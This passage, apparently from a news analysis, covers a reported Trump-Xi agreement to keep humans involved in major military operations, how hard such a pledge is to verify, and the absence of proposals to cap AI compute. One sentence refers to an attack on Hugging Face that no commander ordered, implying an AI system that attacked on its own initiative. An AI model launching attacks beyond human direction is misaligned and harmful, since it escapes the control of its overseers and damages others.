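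The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which outsiders can count, because they can't easily tell whether an officer decided on a strike or merely pressed a button when a computer recommended it.

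The promise also suits AI that people use as a weapon better than AI that acts on its own. It keeps a person in control of the use of force in a major military operation. It wouldn't have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because no commander ordered that attack.

By early December, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered terms for limiting AI itself, such as a ceiling on compute or inspections of its data centres. Trump has opposed new rules, and Xi has called for coordination without saying what China would give up in return. Nobody knows whether Beijing would refuse an agreement to limit AI, because Washington hasn't publicly proposed one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs already on the agenda.
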